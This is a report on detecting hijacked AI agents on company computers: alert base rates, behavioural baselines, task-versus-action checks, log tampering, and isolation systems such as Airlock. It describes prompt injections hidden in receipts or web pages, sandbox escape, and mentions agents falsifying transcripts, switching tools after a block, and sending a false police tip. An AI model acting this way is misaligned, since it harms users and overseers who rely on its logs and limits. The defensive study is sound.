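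An alert's severity was a poor guide to the danger. One rule at one customer produced 55% of all "critical" alerts. The rule flagged the use of the Windows utility Expand.exe as a sign of an intruder moving tools between computers, but a developer's coding agent was using it to set up a shell environment.

Intezer has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells software that sorts alerts automatically, and large numbers of false alerts give customers a reason to buy it. That software had judged 79.8% of the AI-related alerts benign. It closed 81.7% without showing them to an analyst, and only 5.4% went to a person. The study doesn't state how much of the final classification people did by hand. A hijacked agent that looked legitimate could therefore have been classified as noise, and an attack that triggered no alert would not be in the data.

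### What rare attacks do to a good detector

Suppose that 15 of 73,000 events are attacks, and that a detector catches 99% of attacks (its sensitivity) but also flags 1% of harmless events (its false-positive rate).

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | about 15 | fewer than 1 | 15 |
| Harmless events | about 730 | about 72,255 | 72,985 |

Only about 2% of the 745 alarms are true. In general, if π is the base rate (the share of all events that are truly malicious), *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate, then the share of alarms that are true, or precision, is

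precision = π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*f*).

Raising the sensitivity to 100% would change almost nothing here, because the detector already catches nearly all the attacks. The false-positive rate matters far more. It would have to fall to about 0.02%, a fiftieth of its assumed level, for true and false alarms to be equally common. The best method in the Unix experiment had a false-positive rate of 1.4%.

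This example illustrates the arithmetic and is not an estimate of how often agents are hijacked. The real attacks in Intezer's data included phishing emails, which are not evidence of how agents behave. The 73,000 events were also alerts, so a detection rule had already picked them out of far more activity.

Axelsson described this effect for intrusion detection in 2000, but researchers who test detectors on agents still tend to use far too high a proportion of attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) audited 11 evaluations of detectors that look for compromised or abnormal agents in records of their actions. Where the test data mixed good and bad cases, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the cases. None of the evaluations varied this share.

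Abbasi and colleagues then tested their own detectors at lower attack rates. One detector used counts of the tools an agent called, along with general features such as session length. It scored an attacked session higher than a harmless one 88% of the time. But if 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of its alarms would be correct, and at an attack rate of 0.1%, only 0.4% would be. A detector that also considered the order of the calls raised the share of correct alarms to 24% at the 2% attack rate, but it missed about a third of the attacks.

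Precision also depends on the kind of harmless activity in the test. At the same attack rate, the first detector's precision was 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, and 3.9% if all were easily mistaken for attacks. A company whose developers give their agents unusual jobs should expect precision closer to 3.9%.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) shows how a test can overstate how well a detector would work in practice. Its detector, which flags agents that fail at their tasks, had a precision of 97% to 99%, but 144 of the 165 runs were failures, so flagging every run would have given 87%. The paper acknowledges that most flags would be false alarms at realistic failure rates.

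### Varied tasks

A computer-use agent's harmless new task can look as unusual as an attack, because its tasks vary so much. An employee may ask it for an expense report on Monday, resized photos on Tuesday and a comparison of suppliers on Wednesday.

Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, using a Linux agent that did coding, research, computer operations and general assistance. They wanted to detect attacks that alter an agent's memory, instructions or settings. One of their baselines listed every sequence of six system calls (requests a program makes to the operating system) from normal runs of the same kind of work, and flagged any other sequence. It caught all 55 attacks but also flagged 58 of 60 harmless runs, which makes it useless as an alarm.

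A second baseline used the size and timing of changes to the agent's files. A single model for all four kinds of work flagged ten of the 60 harmless runs, while separate models for each kind flagged seven. That difference could be due to chance, because the 60 runs came from only 20 scenarios. The method could judge only 23 of the attacks. It caught 19 of them with the single model and 20 with the separate models.

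*Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Its detector turns each run into a graph of its steps, compares it with 150 typical patterns drawn from 4,494 normal runs, and raises an alarm if the run is far from all of them. It flagged five of 562 harmless runs (0.89%). It also caught every bad run in two sets of attacks and failures, and 82.7% in a third, broader set. When the researchers replaced the 150 patterns with a single one, the detector caught about a third fewer bad runs, so a baseline for an agent with varied work evidently needs many patterns of normal behaviour.

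The harmless runs came from one collection and the bad runs from three others, so the detector may have learned partly to tell the collections apart. It was also weaker on injections hidden in material the agent reads, which is how an expense-report agent would be hijacked. If one session in 1,000 were an attack, the detector would raise about 11 false alarms for every true one, given its rates on the broader set.

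The 150 patterns came from just three simulated environments. A general assistant would need many more patterns, and each one would widen the range of activity that counts as normal.

The overlap also appears in records from the kernel, the core of the operating system. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 4,047 agent sessions. On the most informative kernel features, the median harmless session matched the median malicious one, and the differences were among the most extreme tenth of sessions. An alarm on any single measure, such as the number of programs started, would therefore miss the typical attack. Detectors that combined many features could still separate the two groups to a useful degree, and usually did better when they also had the agent's transcript and list of tools.

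Giving an agent the same task many times can show how much its behaviour normally varies. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) proposes doing this with a separate baseline for each type of scenario, which also accounts for what the agent has accumulated in memory. A company could do this for a dozen standard tasks, but the employee with the photos and the suppliers may never make the same request twice.

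### Model and tool updates

An agent's behaviour can change overnight even if nobody touches the computer, because the vendor can replace the model on its own servers. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* reports a test of a milder change, in which the model stayed the same but its temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choices, was changed. With the old baseline, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.818 to 0.793. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) A new baseline brought it back to 0.814. Replacing the model would probably have a larger effect, and the study was about detecting failed tasks rather than hijackings.

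New tools can degrade detectors much more. In one test, Abbasi and colleagues hid more and more tool names from detectors trained to use those names, to simulate an agent acquiring new tools. With every name hidden, the false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66% for the detector that counted tools, and from 4.5% to 74% for the one that considered their order. When the researchers also hid some names at random during training, the second detector's rate stayed between 5% and 7%.

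A baseline built elsewhere is unlikely to help. None of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on one collection of agent records did better than chance on another, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. The same methods reached 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on the second collection. Some of the highest scores were misleading, because the attacks in that collection used a few fixed phrases, and a simple search for five of them scored 0.998. The researchers advise companies to check a detector's threshold on their own agents before trusting its alarms.

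Updating an outdated baseline was difficult even in the Unix experiment. Schonlau and colleagues generally added only data that had raised no alarm, so that an impostor's commands would not become part of the user's profile. Two of the methods improved with updates. The compression method got worse because excluding unusual data gradually lowered its threshold, until it began to flag a user's normal variation as an intrusion.

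An analyst also has to decide whether a change is a reason for concern. *MCPShield* (2026) describes a system that compares the recent behaviour of an agent's tools with their earlier behaviour and asks a language model to rate the change from 1 to 5. Its signals include new web domains and new connections, but its instructions to the model include a caution that new domains can be harmless. Either a software update or an attacker might add a domain.

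### Too little history

A newly installed agent has no history, and even a large number of records may not make up for that. In the Unix experiment, some users took months to produce the 15,000 commands and others only days. The coding agent that Hernández and Lo Prete recorded started 64 programs in ten seconds. At that pace it would start 5,000 in 13 minutes, possibly all for a single task. The expense-report agent does its main job once a month, so a six-week training period would include only one or two reports.

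The right threshold also depends on the amount of data. Averages over a few sessions vary more than averages over many, so a threshold that suits a month of activity may be far too strict for a day. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposal for monitoring agents for gradual changes in behaviour, reports that a threshold based on the wrong sample size gave a false-positive rate of about 90%.

The same proposal suggests a sensible way to handle uncertain thresholds. A first alarm only sends the case to a person for review, and the system isolates the agent only if the deviation is very large or continues. This limits disruption from false alarms, but it gives a quick attack time to finish, and someone still has to review the alarms.

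### An employee and an agent on one account

Many agents run under the employee's account, so security software records their actions as the employee's. Intezer found that users were often unaware of the activity behind an alert. Before agents, that would have been a strong sign that an intruder had taken over the machine. Now the analyst first has to find out whether an agent did it.

Behavioural baselining has two problems when a computer-use agent runs under an employee's account. When the employee first installs the agent, the account suddenly runs hundreds of commands an hour, and much of this activity looks abnormal. After the company rebuilds the baseline, the account's normal range covers both a person who rarely opens a shell and a program that uses one constantly. An intruder who steals the employee's password can then run many commands without standing out.

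The process tree can separate the agent's commands from the employee's, but not their clicks in a shared browser.

King and colleagues avoided the problem by running each session in its own container. In a check of 30 sessions that ran three at a time, none of the 8,240 recorded events ended up in the wrong session's log. But they exclude agents built into desktop applications, the kind that shares an employee's account. Microsoft offers sign-in baselines only for agents that have their own identity in its Entra system. Separate accounts would make other baselines cleaner too.

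### Misconduct in the training data

An agent that was already hijacked or misbehaving during the training period will look ordinary later, as will an intruder who was in the network before the first baseline. For example, OpenAI's agents began leaving notes in the package repository in May 2026, so a baseline of the repository's June traffic would have included those notes.

*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) studies the effect of contaminating up to 10% of the training data in factories and similar plants. An attacker may add the bad records deliberately, or someone may introduce them by mislabelling old data or exporting it incorrectly. In the Unix experiment, the uniqueness method was especially vulnerable because an impostor's rare commands stopped being new once they entered the profile. The method's designers therefore used a stricter threshold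 for adding data than for raising alarms.

*Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) argues for removing bad records before training, and warns that generating artificial examples to enlarge a small dataset can copy the contamination. Cleaning is easiest when the bad records contain known malware. It is much harder when an agent misused permitted tools, because someone has to recognise the misconduct in old records before a baseline exists.

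Bad habits can have the same effect without any attack. If most developers at a company run their agents with permission-bypass flags, those flags become part of the baseline. Intezer considers use of these flags the main security risk in its data. A baseline only shows whether conduct is usual, so judging whether it is allowed requires checking the company's rules.

### Harm made of normal actions

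Some harm results from a series of actions that are each normal on their own. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples, neither involving an attacker. In the first, a hospital agent brings forward several patients' discharges, each for a good reason, but together they break a rule about how long patients must stay under observation. In the second, an agent that manages a mobile network lowers the priority of the emergency services' connection in steps. Each step passes its own check, but the connection ends up taking longer to recover than the rules allow.

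A baseline for the whole sequence might catch such cases if it included the right total, such as the hours of observation across all patients. But someone would have to know that this total mattered, and then it would be simpler to enforce the rule directly.

If a harmful session matches a harmless one on every feature in the baseline, as with Canale and Soulis's behavioural twins, both get the same score. A longer training period won't change this, and more detailed features help only if the harm affects their values.

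### Narrow agents and stable facts

Most of these failures are less serious for an agent with a few fixed duties. *TraceAegis* (2025) checks each agent run against the steps that stay the same from run to run and the conditions those steps should meet. One of its test cases is an agent that sorts patients at a clinic. According to *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026), the method achieved an F1 score above 0.94 but needs labelled templates for every scenario. A few templates can cover a clinic's routine but not a general assistant's work. The same paper cites a detector trained on 35,000 artificial traces that wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless data.

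A payroll agent is an even simpler case. It might run once a month, read the staff records, calculate pay and send a payment file to the bank. The table compares it with a general desktop assistant.

| Feature | Payroll agent | General desktop assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Time of activity | Around payday | Whenever the employee wants something |
| Destinations | Staff database, payroll system and bank | Potentially any website |
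| Data sent | One file of similar size each month | Anything from a search term to a folder of videos |
| Programs started | The same few | New scripts for many tasks |
| Alarm worth investigating | Any fourth destination | Access to a password store, or a very large upload to a site new to the company |

Destinations and data volumes are useful here because they depend on the agent's job. If the vendor updates the model, the payroll agent may write its scripts differently, but it still has no reason to contact a fourth destination. Microsoft's service uses this kind of information to flag an agent that accesses resources it doesn't usually use or signs in much more often than before. All of its agent detections currently run offline, so they are more useful for investigation than for stopping the first harmful action.

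The number of false alarms also depends on the number of sessions. With a false-positive rate of 1%, a payroll agent that runs 12 times a year would cause a false alarm about once in eight years. If 200 employees each gave an assistant 20 tasks a day, the same rate would produce 40 false alarms a day. The share of alarms that are real might be just as low for the payroll agent, but the finance department could easily check each one.

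A payroll baseline can even reveal the replaced bank account number, which process and network records don't show. The finance department could compare each payment file with the previous month's and call the employees whose account numbers changed. There should be few to call, because people seldom change banks.

Baselining has problems even when an agent's duties are fixed. The payroll agent runs only 12 times a year, so its baseline rests on little data, and December bonuses or a change of bank may look abnormal. But the people who run payroll know about such changes in advance and can adjust the baseline. When the desktop assistant visits an unfamiliar website, often only the employee who made the request knows why.

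## Does comparing actions with the assigned task expose a hijacked agent?

Many agents record the employee's request, the material they read and the actions they chose. A security team can compare this with the operating system's record of what happened on the computer. The comparison can expose a hijacked agent if both records are complete and the attacker wanted something the employee had not asked for. It is much less effective if the request was vague or the harmful actions look like part of the task.

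### Context and outcomes

The security company Origin argued for this approach in November 2025. *The Era of Semantic Security* (Hand, 2025) compares an agent that searches the downloads folder for a draft with one that reads the same folder to steal business information. Both call the same system functions on the same files, so their individual events look alike. Hand wants security software to check whether the user requested the access, whether it suits the user's role, and where the data went.

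This argument comes from a vendor. *Prelude is now Origin* (Thompson, 2026) describes Origin, formerly Prelude, as an endpoint AI observability company, so Origin benefits if customers decide that their existing tools lack context. The argument is consistent with Sophos's alerts and Elastic's unexplained tunnels. But Hand overstates it by calling legitimate and illegitimate use indistinguishable, because some outcomes, such as a copied account database, are suspicious in almost any context. Hand also gives no detection rates.

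Elastic puts more weight on outcomes. After the tunnel case, it advised security teams to keep high-severity outcomes "loud", meaning they should never close an alert about a tunnel or a new startup program just because a trusted agent is in the process tree. It advised analysts to then reconstruct the session and record both explanations if the evidence supports both.

The two positions are compatible if the outcome triggers the alert and the analyst then uses the context to judge the case. This is safer than letting context suppress the alert, because a missing or misread request can't hide a theft. But analysts will have to review many tunnels that developers wanted.

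### Collecting and linking the records

If EDR software reports that the expense-report agent has uploaded a file to an unfamiliar address, the analyst first needs the employee's prompt and the agent's tool calls. Some agents can send these to a company server. Niemi's *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* describes logs that include the user's request, each tool's name and result, and whether a person or a setting approved the action. Claude Code leaves out the text of prompts and the details of tool calls unless the company turns them on.

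The next step is to match each tool call to its process and connection. Elastic's security team does this by time and computer, and Microsoft lets Defender customers search agent activity alongside process, file, network and identity records. On a busy laptop, matching by time can easily link the wrong events.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) checks whether a process descends from the agent, whether it acted within a fraction of a second of the model's reply, and whether file names, addresses or commands from the reply reappear in the system event. It uses eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the Linux kernel, and captures the agent's messages to the model before they are encrypted. A second language model then reviews the combined record.

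In one AgentSight test, an agent assigned to build a program read a web page containing a hidden instruction to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the model reviewing them concluded that the agent's actions did not fit its stated goal. This one successful case does not establish a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. AgentSight slowed three programming tasks by an average of 2.9%.

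AgentSight's clues fail if a hijacked agent schedules a script to run after the agent has closed, because the script's process does not descend from the agent and the script runs long after the model's reply.

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attaches a label to each exchange with the model. The label passes to the processes the agent starts, the files they write, and any program that later opens those files. In one test, AgentLoupe traced a delayed connection to the request that had produced the script that made it. In another, it traced a harmful command to an instruction that an earlier session had left in a file.

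AgentLoupe slowed three tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%, while AgentSight slowed the same tasks by 1.7% to 4.5%. Bao and colleagues argue from AgentSight's design that it would have missed both attacks, but they did not test this. They also did not measure how often labels spread to unrelated activity or fail to reach related activity.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes another system, which tracks only processes and files and slowed its test workloads by 0.2% to 3.5%. The system is designed not to judge intent, so an analyst would still need to get the prompt from elsewhere.

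### Finding the source of an instruction

A causal graph of system events cannot show which receipt or email, if any, prompted the upload. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also uses the agent's recorded reasoning to try to find the source.

AgentTracer starts from a suspicious action and goes back to the nearest earlier user request. A language model reads the agent's reasoning to work out which piece of information led to each tool call. AgentTracer then checks whether each call matches the request in its action, its target and any conditions. For the expense report, uploading is permitted, but an address other than the finance website would be the wrong target.

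AgentTracer helps an analyst distinguish a hijacked agent from a misbehaving one by tracing calls that don't match the assigned task back to their source. If the source is outside material, such as a receipt, the system reports a prompt injection and where the text reached the agent. Otherwise, the agent may have misunderstood the request or made an error.

Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on 300 successful attacks from each of two collections, AgentDyn and InjecAgent, mixed into logs of 1,800 ordinary requests and 9,000 ordinary tool calls. AgentTracer recognised 98.7% of the AgentDyn attacks and 96.0% of the InjecAgent attacks. It found the exact point of injection in 93.3% and 95.0%, respectively.

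AgentTracer started each of these tests with the suspicious event already identified, so the results show how well it can investigate an alert, not how many alerts it would raise on its own. AgentTracer also depends on the agent's stated reasoning, which Anthropic found unreliable in its hacking tests.

### Which facts explain the upload?

The table shows how additional facts could change the analyst's view of the same upload.

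| Added fact | Where to find it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The employee told the agent to use this address | The prompt | Legitimate |
| The finance department recently moved its upload page there | The finance department | Legitimate |
| The finance website rejected the file, and the agent chose a conversion service on its own | Tool results and the agent's reasoning | Mistaken, because the agent exceeded its task |
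| A receipt told the agent to send files there, and the agent then did so | The receipt's text and the order of tool calls | Hijacked |
| No tool call corresponds to the upload | Both records | Unresolved: the agent's log may be incomplete, or another program may have sent the file |

Hidden text in a receipt does not by itself prove a hijacking, because the agent may have read the text and ignored it. The analyst has to connect the text to the upload. The employee's prompt can also mislead the analyst. If the employee copied the address from a phishing email, the employee was deceived, and the agent did what its user asked.

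### Testing a combined detector

*Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents AScope, a detector that combines agents' messages and tool calls with process, file and network events. AScope aligns the two sets of records by time and joins related events into paths. A language model marks sensitive information, such as passwords, and AScope ranks the paths by the sensitivity of the data, the type of action and how far the company trusts the destination.

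A second model reviews the highest-ranked paths. It checks whether the actions fit the user's request, whether sensitive data went to an untrusted destination, and whether control passed without permission to something with higher privileges. For example, the upload of receipts might fail the first two checks.

The researchers first used AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, to compare AScope with an existing detector, AlignmentCheck. As Abbasi and colleagues describe AlignmentCheck, a model reads the user's request and the list of actions, then checks whether the newest action serves an aim that did not come from the user. Both detectors used GPT-5.6 Sol as their model and examined 645 runs.

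| Result | AScope | AlignmentCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks detected | 284 of 288 (98.6%) | 284 of 288 (98.6%) |
| Other runs flagged | 81 of 357 (22.7%) | 35 of 357 (9.8%) |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 77.8% | 89.0% |

The simpler detector did better, but AgentDojo has no operating-system records, so this test could not show the benefit of combining the two kinds of records. Each of the "other runs" also included a failed attempt to hijack the agent. A security team might want to know about such an attempt, and the false-alarm rate on ordinary office work could be quite different.

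If the detection and false-alarm rates did carry over, but one session in 1,000 were hijacked rather than the benchmark's nearly 45%, AScope would raise about 230 false alarms for every true one, and AlignmentCheck would raise about 99.

Cai and colleagues' second test did include system records. They built ten attack scenarios, each with several agents working together and about 2,000 log entries. The detectors had to identify the 72 agents, processes, files and connections involved in the attacks.

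| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AScope | 76.4% | 96.5% | 85.3% |
| The same reviewing model, given raw logs | 20.8% | 23.1% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 30.6% | 43.1% | 35.8% |
| G-SafeGuard | 19.1% | 6.5% | 9.5% |

The gap between the first two rows is the best evidence for linking the records, because the model and policies were the same in both. AScope correctly identified 55 of the 72 items and wrongly flagged two. It did worse on complete paths, recovering 13 of 23, with at least one in every scenario, and reporting three false ones.

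All ten scenarios contained attacks, so the test does not show how often AScope would raise an alarm about a harmless session. Analysis took between 52 and 197 seconds per scenario, depending on the model, which is fast enough for an investigation but usually too slow to stop an upload. With the best-scoring model, AScope found only 54% of the sensitive items, and an item it misses can't trigger the check on where sensitive data went.

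### What happened at Uber

*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Uber had used for more than ten months, covering over 7,200 computers and 10,000 agent sessions a day. Once an hour, a program on each laptop collects the prompts, reasoning and tool calls that agents such as Cursor and Claude Code have saved. One model quickly dismisses clearly harmless sessions. A second model investigates the rest and can look up company policies, known attacks and the source code of the tools an agent used.

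On the researchers' benchmark of 302 tasks, ADR caught 28 of 42 attacks (67%) and raised no false alarms on the 260 harmless tasks. Three other detectors each caught 8 to 17 attacks and flagged 30 to 40 harmless tasks. ADR took an average of 18.5 seconds and cost 2.4 cents per task. Sending every task straight to the second model caught about 80% of the attacks but cost more and produced two false alarms.

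A detector that raises no false alarms on 260 tasks could still have an actual false-alarm rate of about 1%. At 10,000 sessions a day, that would be about 100 false alarms daily.

In daily use at Uber, analysts judged 49% of ADR's alerts false. Many of these came from long, complicated sessions, such as analyzing a large codebase. Another 17% were correct detections of harmless activity, mostly the company's own security tests. The remaining 34% were real problems, most often passwords or other credentials accidentally shared outside the company.

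The deployment shows that a large company can collect and review this material routinely. It is weaker evidence about hijacked agents, because the injection attacks that Li and colleagues say ADR detected at Uber were exercises and reconstructions. Alerts often appeared after credentials had already left the company, so Uber added a simple filter that blocks prompts containing them. The filter correctly identified 206 credentials and made six mistakes.

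### Vague requests and changed plans

A vague request such as "Sort out my expenses" could include converting a file, or even emailing a hotel for a missing receipt. AgentTracer uses general knowledge about tasks to fill in the steps that such requests leave out. For example, an agent asked to send a report may first find and read it. One of the auditing prompts that Cai and colleagues published skips the comparison with the user's intent if that intent is not explicit. This avoids guessing but leaves vague requests without that check.

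*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) proposes comparing actions with the agent's standing purpose and limits instead of relying on one request. On AgentDojo, this method achieved an AUROC of 0.949, compared with 0.909 for AlignmentCheck. The method suits an agent that only prepares expense reports, but a general assistant's purpose is so broad that almost any upload could fit it.

Agents also change plans for good reasons. AgentTracer allows some follow-up steps after a failure, such as searching a permitted folder for a missing file or asking the user where it is. AgentTracer leaves failed calls out of its graph because they did not become steps in an attack. A live detector should keep them, since a blocked attempt to send receipts to a stranger is still evidence of hijacking.

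An agent can also change its method in a way that fits the user's request but breaks a company rule, as may have happened when Codex switched download tools after a block. Comparing that switch with a request to install Python might reveal nothing wrong.

### Missing, altered and private records

The agent's log and the system's record can disagree even if nobody has tampered with either. *Mind the Gap* (Holmwood, 2026), another Origin study, compared Claude Code's network traffic and log with the processes that Windows recorded. In one session, 27 process starts had no matching entry in either the traffic or the log. The Claude Code software had started 26 of them for its own purposes, including version-control commands and a check for other editors. An analyst who treated every unmatched process as hostile would raise many false alarms.

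The system events also had no identifier for the tool call that caused them. Holmwood could match events to tool calls because the test commands contained a special marker, which ordinary commands lack. Claude Code's log records the command the model requested, but Windows may run a slightly different one after filling in a variable. Holmwood concludes that analysts need both records, since the agent's log can be wrong about what ran and the system's record does not include the prompt.

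Deliberate changes to the log are a more serious problem. AgentTracer assumes that an attacker cannot alter the agent's log, but METR found small falsifications in some of the transcripts from OpenAI's agents. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes a log of Cursor's actions on more than 1,100 computers and acknowledges that a developer with administrator rights could remove the logging. Elastic treats a computer that stays active after its agent records stop as a warning sign.

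Elastic deliberately left prompts, model replies and file contents out of that log. This made it easier to assure developers that nobody was reading their conversations, but the log therefore doesn't show what the user asked for. Uber collects prompts and keeps its records for 13 months, removing secrets where possible and giving only security staff access. Each company has to decide how much of its employees' work to store for occasional investigations.

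### Judges that read hostile text

A language model that reviews the agent's work may read the same receipt that hijacked the agent, and the text could influence the reviewer too. Li and colleagues list this among the risks to ADR. They fix their prompt and model versions and repeat their tests before each update. This can catch a reviewer that has become worse, but it doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will resist an unfamiliar injection.

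A company can reduce the risk by showing the reviewer only the request and the agent's actions, much as AlignmentCheck does. The reviewer would then see less of the outsider's text, but it could not check whether an instruction came from a receipt. The company should also alert an analyst to serious outcomes, such as the agent reading a password store, even if the reviewer approves the action.

### Harm that fits the task

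If a user tells an agent to pay a bill saved on the laptop, AgentTracer lets the agent take the payee and the amount from the bill, because the user has authorised this, but it does not let the agent take new tasks from it. This limit is sensible, but it does not stop a forged bill that names a criminal as the payee. The agent would pay the criminal, and the payment would match the request in its action, target and conditions.

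The user can also be the one who intends harm. If an employee who is about to join a competitor asks the agent to upload the customer list to a private account, the agent's actions match the request. To catch this, the company would have to compare the actions with its own rules about customer data.

Other requests harm people outside the company. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police arguably fitted its assignment, so a reviewer who asked only whether the agent had followed its instructions could have approved it. To object, the reviewer would have had to ask whether the tip was true and how it might affect a murder investigation.

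## Can separate identities and isolation make agents easier to judge?

An analyst has to know who took an action before she can judge whether it was right. If an agent shares the employee's account, the records may list only the employee.

When someone signs in to Windows, it gives each program they start a token that names their account. Windows checks the token when the program opens a file and uses the same account name in its logs. An agent that the employee starts also gets the employee's token, so the log shows that the employee's account changed the expense report, but not whether the employee or the agent did it. The finance website's log has the same gap if the agent works in a browser where the employee has already signed in.

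The table shows four remedies, applied to the expense-report agent. A company can combine them.

| Remedy | What changes for the agent | What the analyst gains |
|---|---|---|
| Separate operating-system account | It works under its own account and opens only what that account may open | Computer logs that name the agent |
| Separate credentials | It signs in to the finance website with its own login, which can submit reports but not approve them | Website logs that name the agent, and a login that IT can cancel without locking out the employee |
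| Container or virtual machine | Its programs run in a closed-off part of the computer, or in a simulated second computer | A boundary that separates the agent's programs from everyone else's |
| List of permitted destinations and operations | It may read the receipts, write one spreadsheet and contact the finance website | A record of every refused attempt |

### Agent accounts on Windows

Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes an agent workspace, a separate Windows session in which an agent has its own account and desktop. The agent can click through a spreadsheet there while the user does other work on the same computer. Copilot Actions, a Microsoft assistant that operates apps and files, works this way. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) explains that Copilot Actions runs applications under the agent account, which distinguishes its work from the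 user's. Administrators can follow that work with their usual event-log tools, according to Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025).

The workspace still leaves the agent a good deal of access. Once the user consents, the agent can read and change files in Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. The user can grant this access always, be asked each time, or never grant it, but the choice covers all six folders together. An employee who wants the agent to read a folder of receipts in Documents must also give it the rest of Documents and the other five folders. By default, the agent can also use any app installed for all users and any folder open to all signed-in users.

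The setting is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and it then applies to everyone who uses the computer. Microsoft also listed side effects of treating an agent as a second user. Windows might warn the employee at shutdown that someone else was still using the PC, and on some company computers the agent's profile folders remained after its work ended. Finding such a folder therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an intruder created the account.

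Microsoft last updated this description in December 2025, when the workspace was a preview for Windows Insiders, people who test unfinished versions of Windows. In 2026 Microsoft introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a toolkit that developers can use to confine agents. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes two levels of confinement. Process isolation restricts the files and websites a program can reach but leaves the program in the user's environment. GitHub's command-line version of Copilot uses process isolation for code that the model generates. Session isolation gives the agent a separate account and keeps it away from the user's desktop, clipboard and keyboard, and Windows attributes everything in the session to the agent.

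Session isolation is the better fit for an agent that operates the screen. But Microsoft said in June that the first release would support only non-interactive sessions, which suit background work better than clicking through a spreadsheet.

MXC became generally available on Windows 11 in October 2026, but the identity features were less complete. Microsoft said that its identity service, Entra, would "soon" help distinguish an agent's activity from a user's. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that Intune policies for managing MXC's process containers were also still to come.

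Some agents will keep working in the user's own session. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes tags that Windows can attach to an agent's processes and tokens. A tag should identify a shell that the agent started. It's less clear that it would identify the agent's click in a browser the user had opened, because the browser's process and token would still be the user's.

### OpenShell on Linux

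Nvidia's OpenShell, which runs agents such as OpenClaw, focuses more on controlling network access. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works on Linux. The agent runs in a sandbox whose only network path leads to a supervisor, a separate program that holds the rules. When the agent tries to contact a website, a small helper program passes the request to the supervisor. The supervisor checks the rules, adds any password or key the website needs, and opens the connection itself. A Linux feature called Landlock limits which files the agent can open.

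Microsoft's description of the agent workspace deals mainly with accounts, folders and apps. OpenShell also controls where the agent can connect and which credentials it uses there. MXC can restrict network destinations too, which narrows the difference, and Nvidia is bringing OpenShell to Windows on top of MXC.

### Airlock

If an agent breaks out of its sandbox and takes over the operating system that the supervisor runs on, it may be able to change the supervisor's rules and logs. Microsoft acknowledges research showing that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes, so this is a practical concern.

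Airlock, published in November 2026 by Abdollahi and colleagues at Imperial College London and Microsoft, puts the agent in one virtual machine and OpenShell's supervisor in another. Security features in the processor and its firmware keep the two apart and protect both from the computer's main operating system. The agent's machine has no disk or network connection of its own, so it has to send every file and network request to the supervisor's machine, which carries out or refuses the request. The agent holds only fake credentials, which the supervisor replaces with the real ones in requests that the rules allow.

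Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the agent may be malicious from the start, fully control its own virtual machine, and collude with the computer's main operating system. They trust the processor, its firmware, the supervisor's machine and the user who chooses the rules. Airlock does not guarantee protection against physical attacks, deliberate disruption or misuse of services that the agent is allowed to contact. It reduces opportunities for secret communication with the main operating system but does not eliminate them.

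The supervisor's machine also keeps a log of the rules in force, the decision on each file request and the destination of each connection. Every record includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one, so changing a record later would create a mismatch. The machine sends the records in batches to an outside service that can add entries but never alter or delete them. An encrypted web connection opens only after the service has stored the record of that connection. File records reach the service within a couple of seconds, so an attacker who took over the supervisor's machine might erase the last few seconds of file records, but not earlier ones.

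Someone who checks the ledger can verify which software wrote it and that nobody has changed, reordered or removed the stored records. This is an improvement on a transcript that the agent can falsify, as some of OpenAI's agents did. But the ledger records where uploads go, not what they contain, and it combines all reads and writes of an open file into one entry. It therefore could not show that a bank account number in an expense report had been replaced.

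Abdollahi and colleagues measured the cost by giving OpenClaw 12 tasks, six times each.

| Set-up | Average time per task |
|---|---|
| OpenShell in one virtual machine | 85.7 seconds |
| Airlock without the ledger | 91.4 seconds |
| Airlock with the ledger | 95.0 seconds |

The full system took about 11% longer. This overhead looks small because most of each task was spent waiting for the AI model. The time spent on the computer itself rose by a third, from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds, even without the ledger. Large transfers between the two virtual machines ran at less than half the speed of transfers within one.

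These figures are provisional. No commercial processor with the necessary features was available, so the tests ran on a development board that imitates those features in software. The agent also took a different number of steps from run to run. Tasks that mainly used the disk finished 4% faster with Airlock, apparently because the agent happened to take fewer steps.

### Proof of an action and proof of permission

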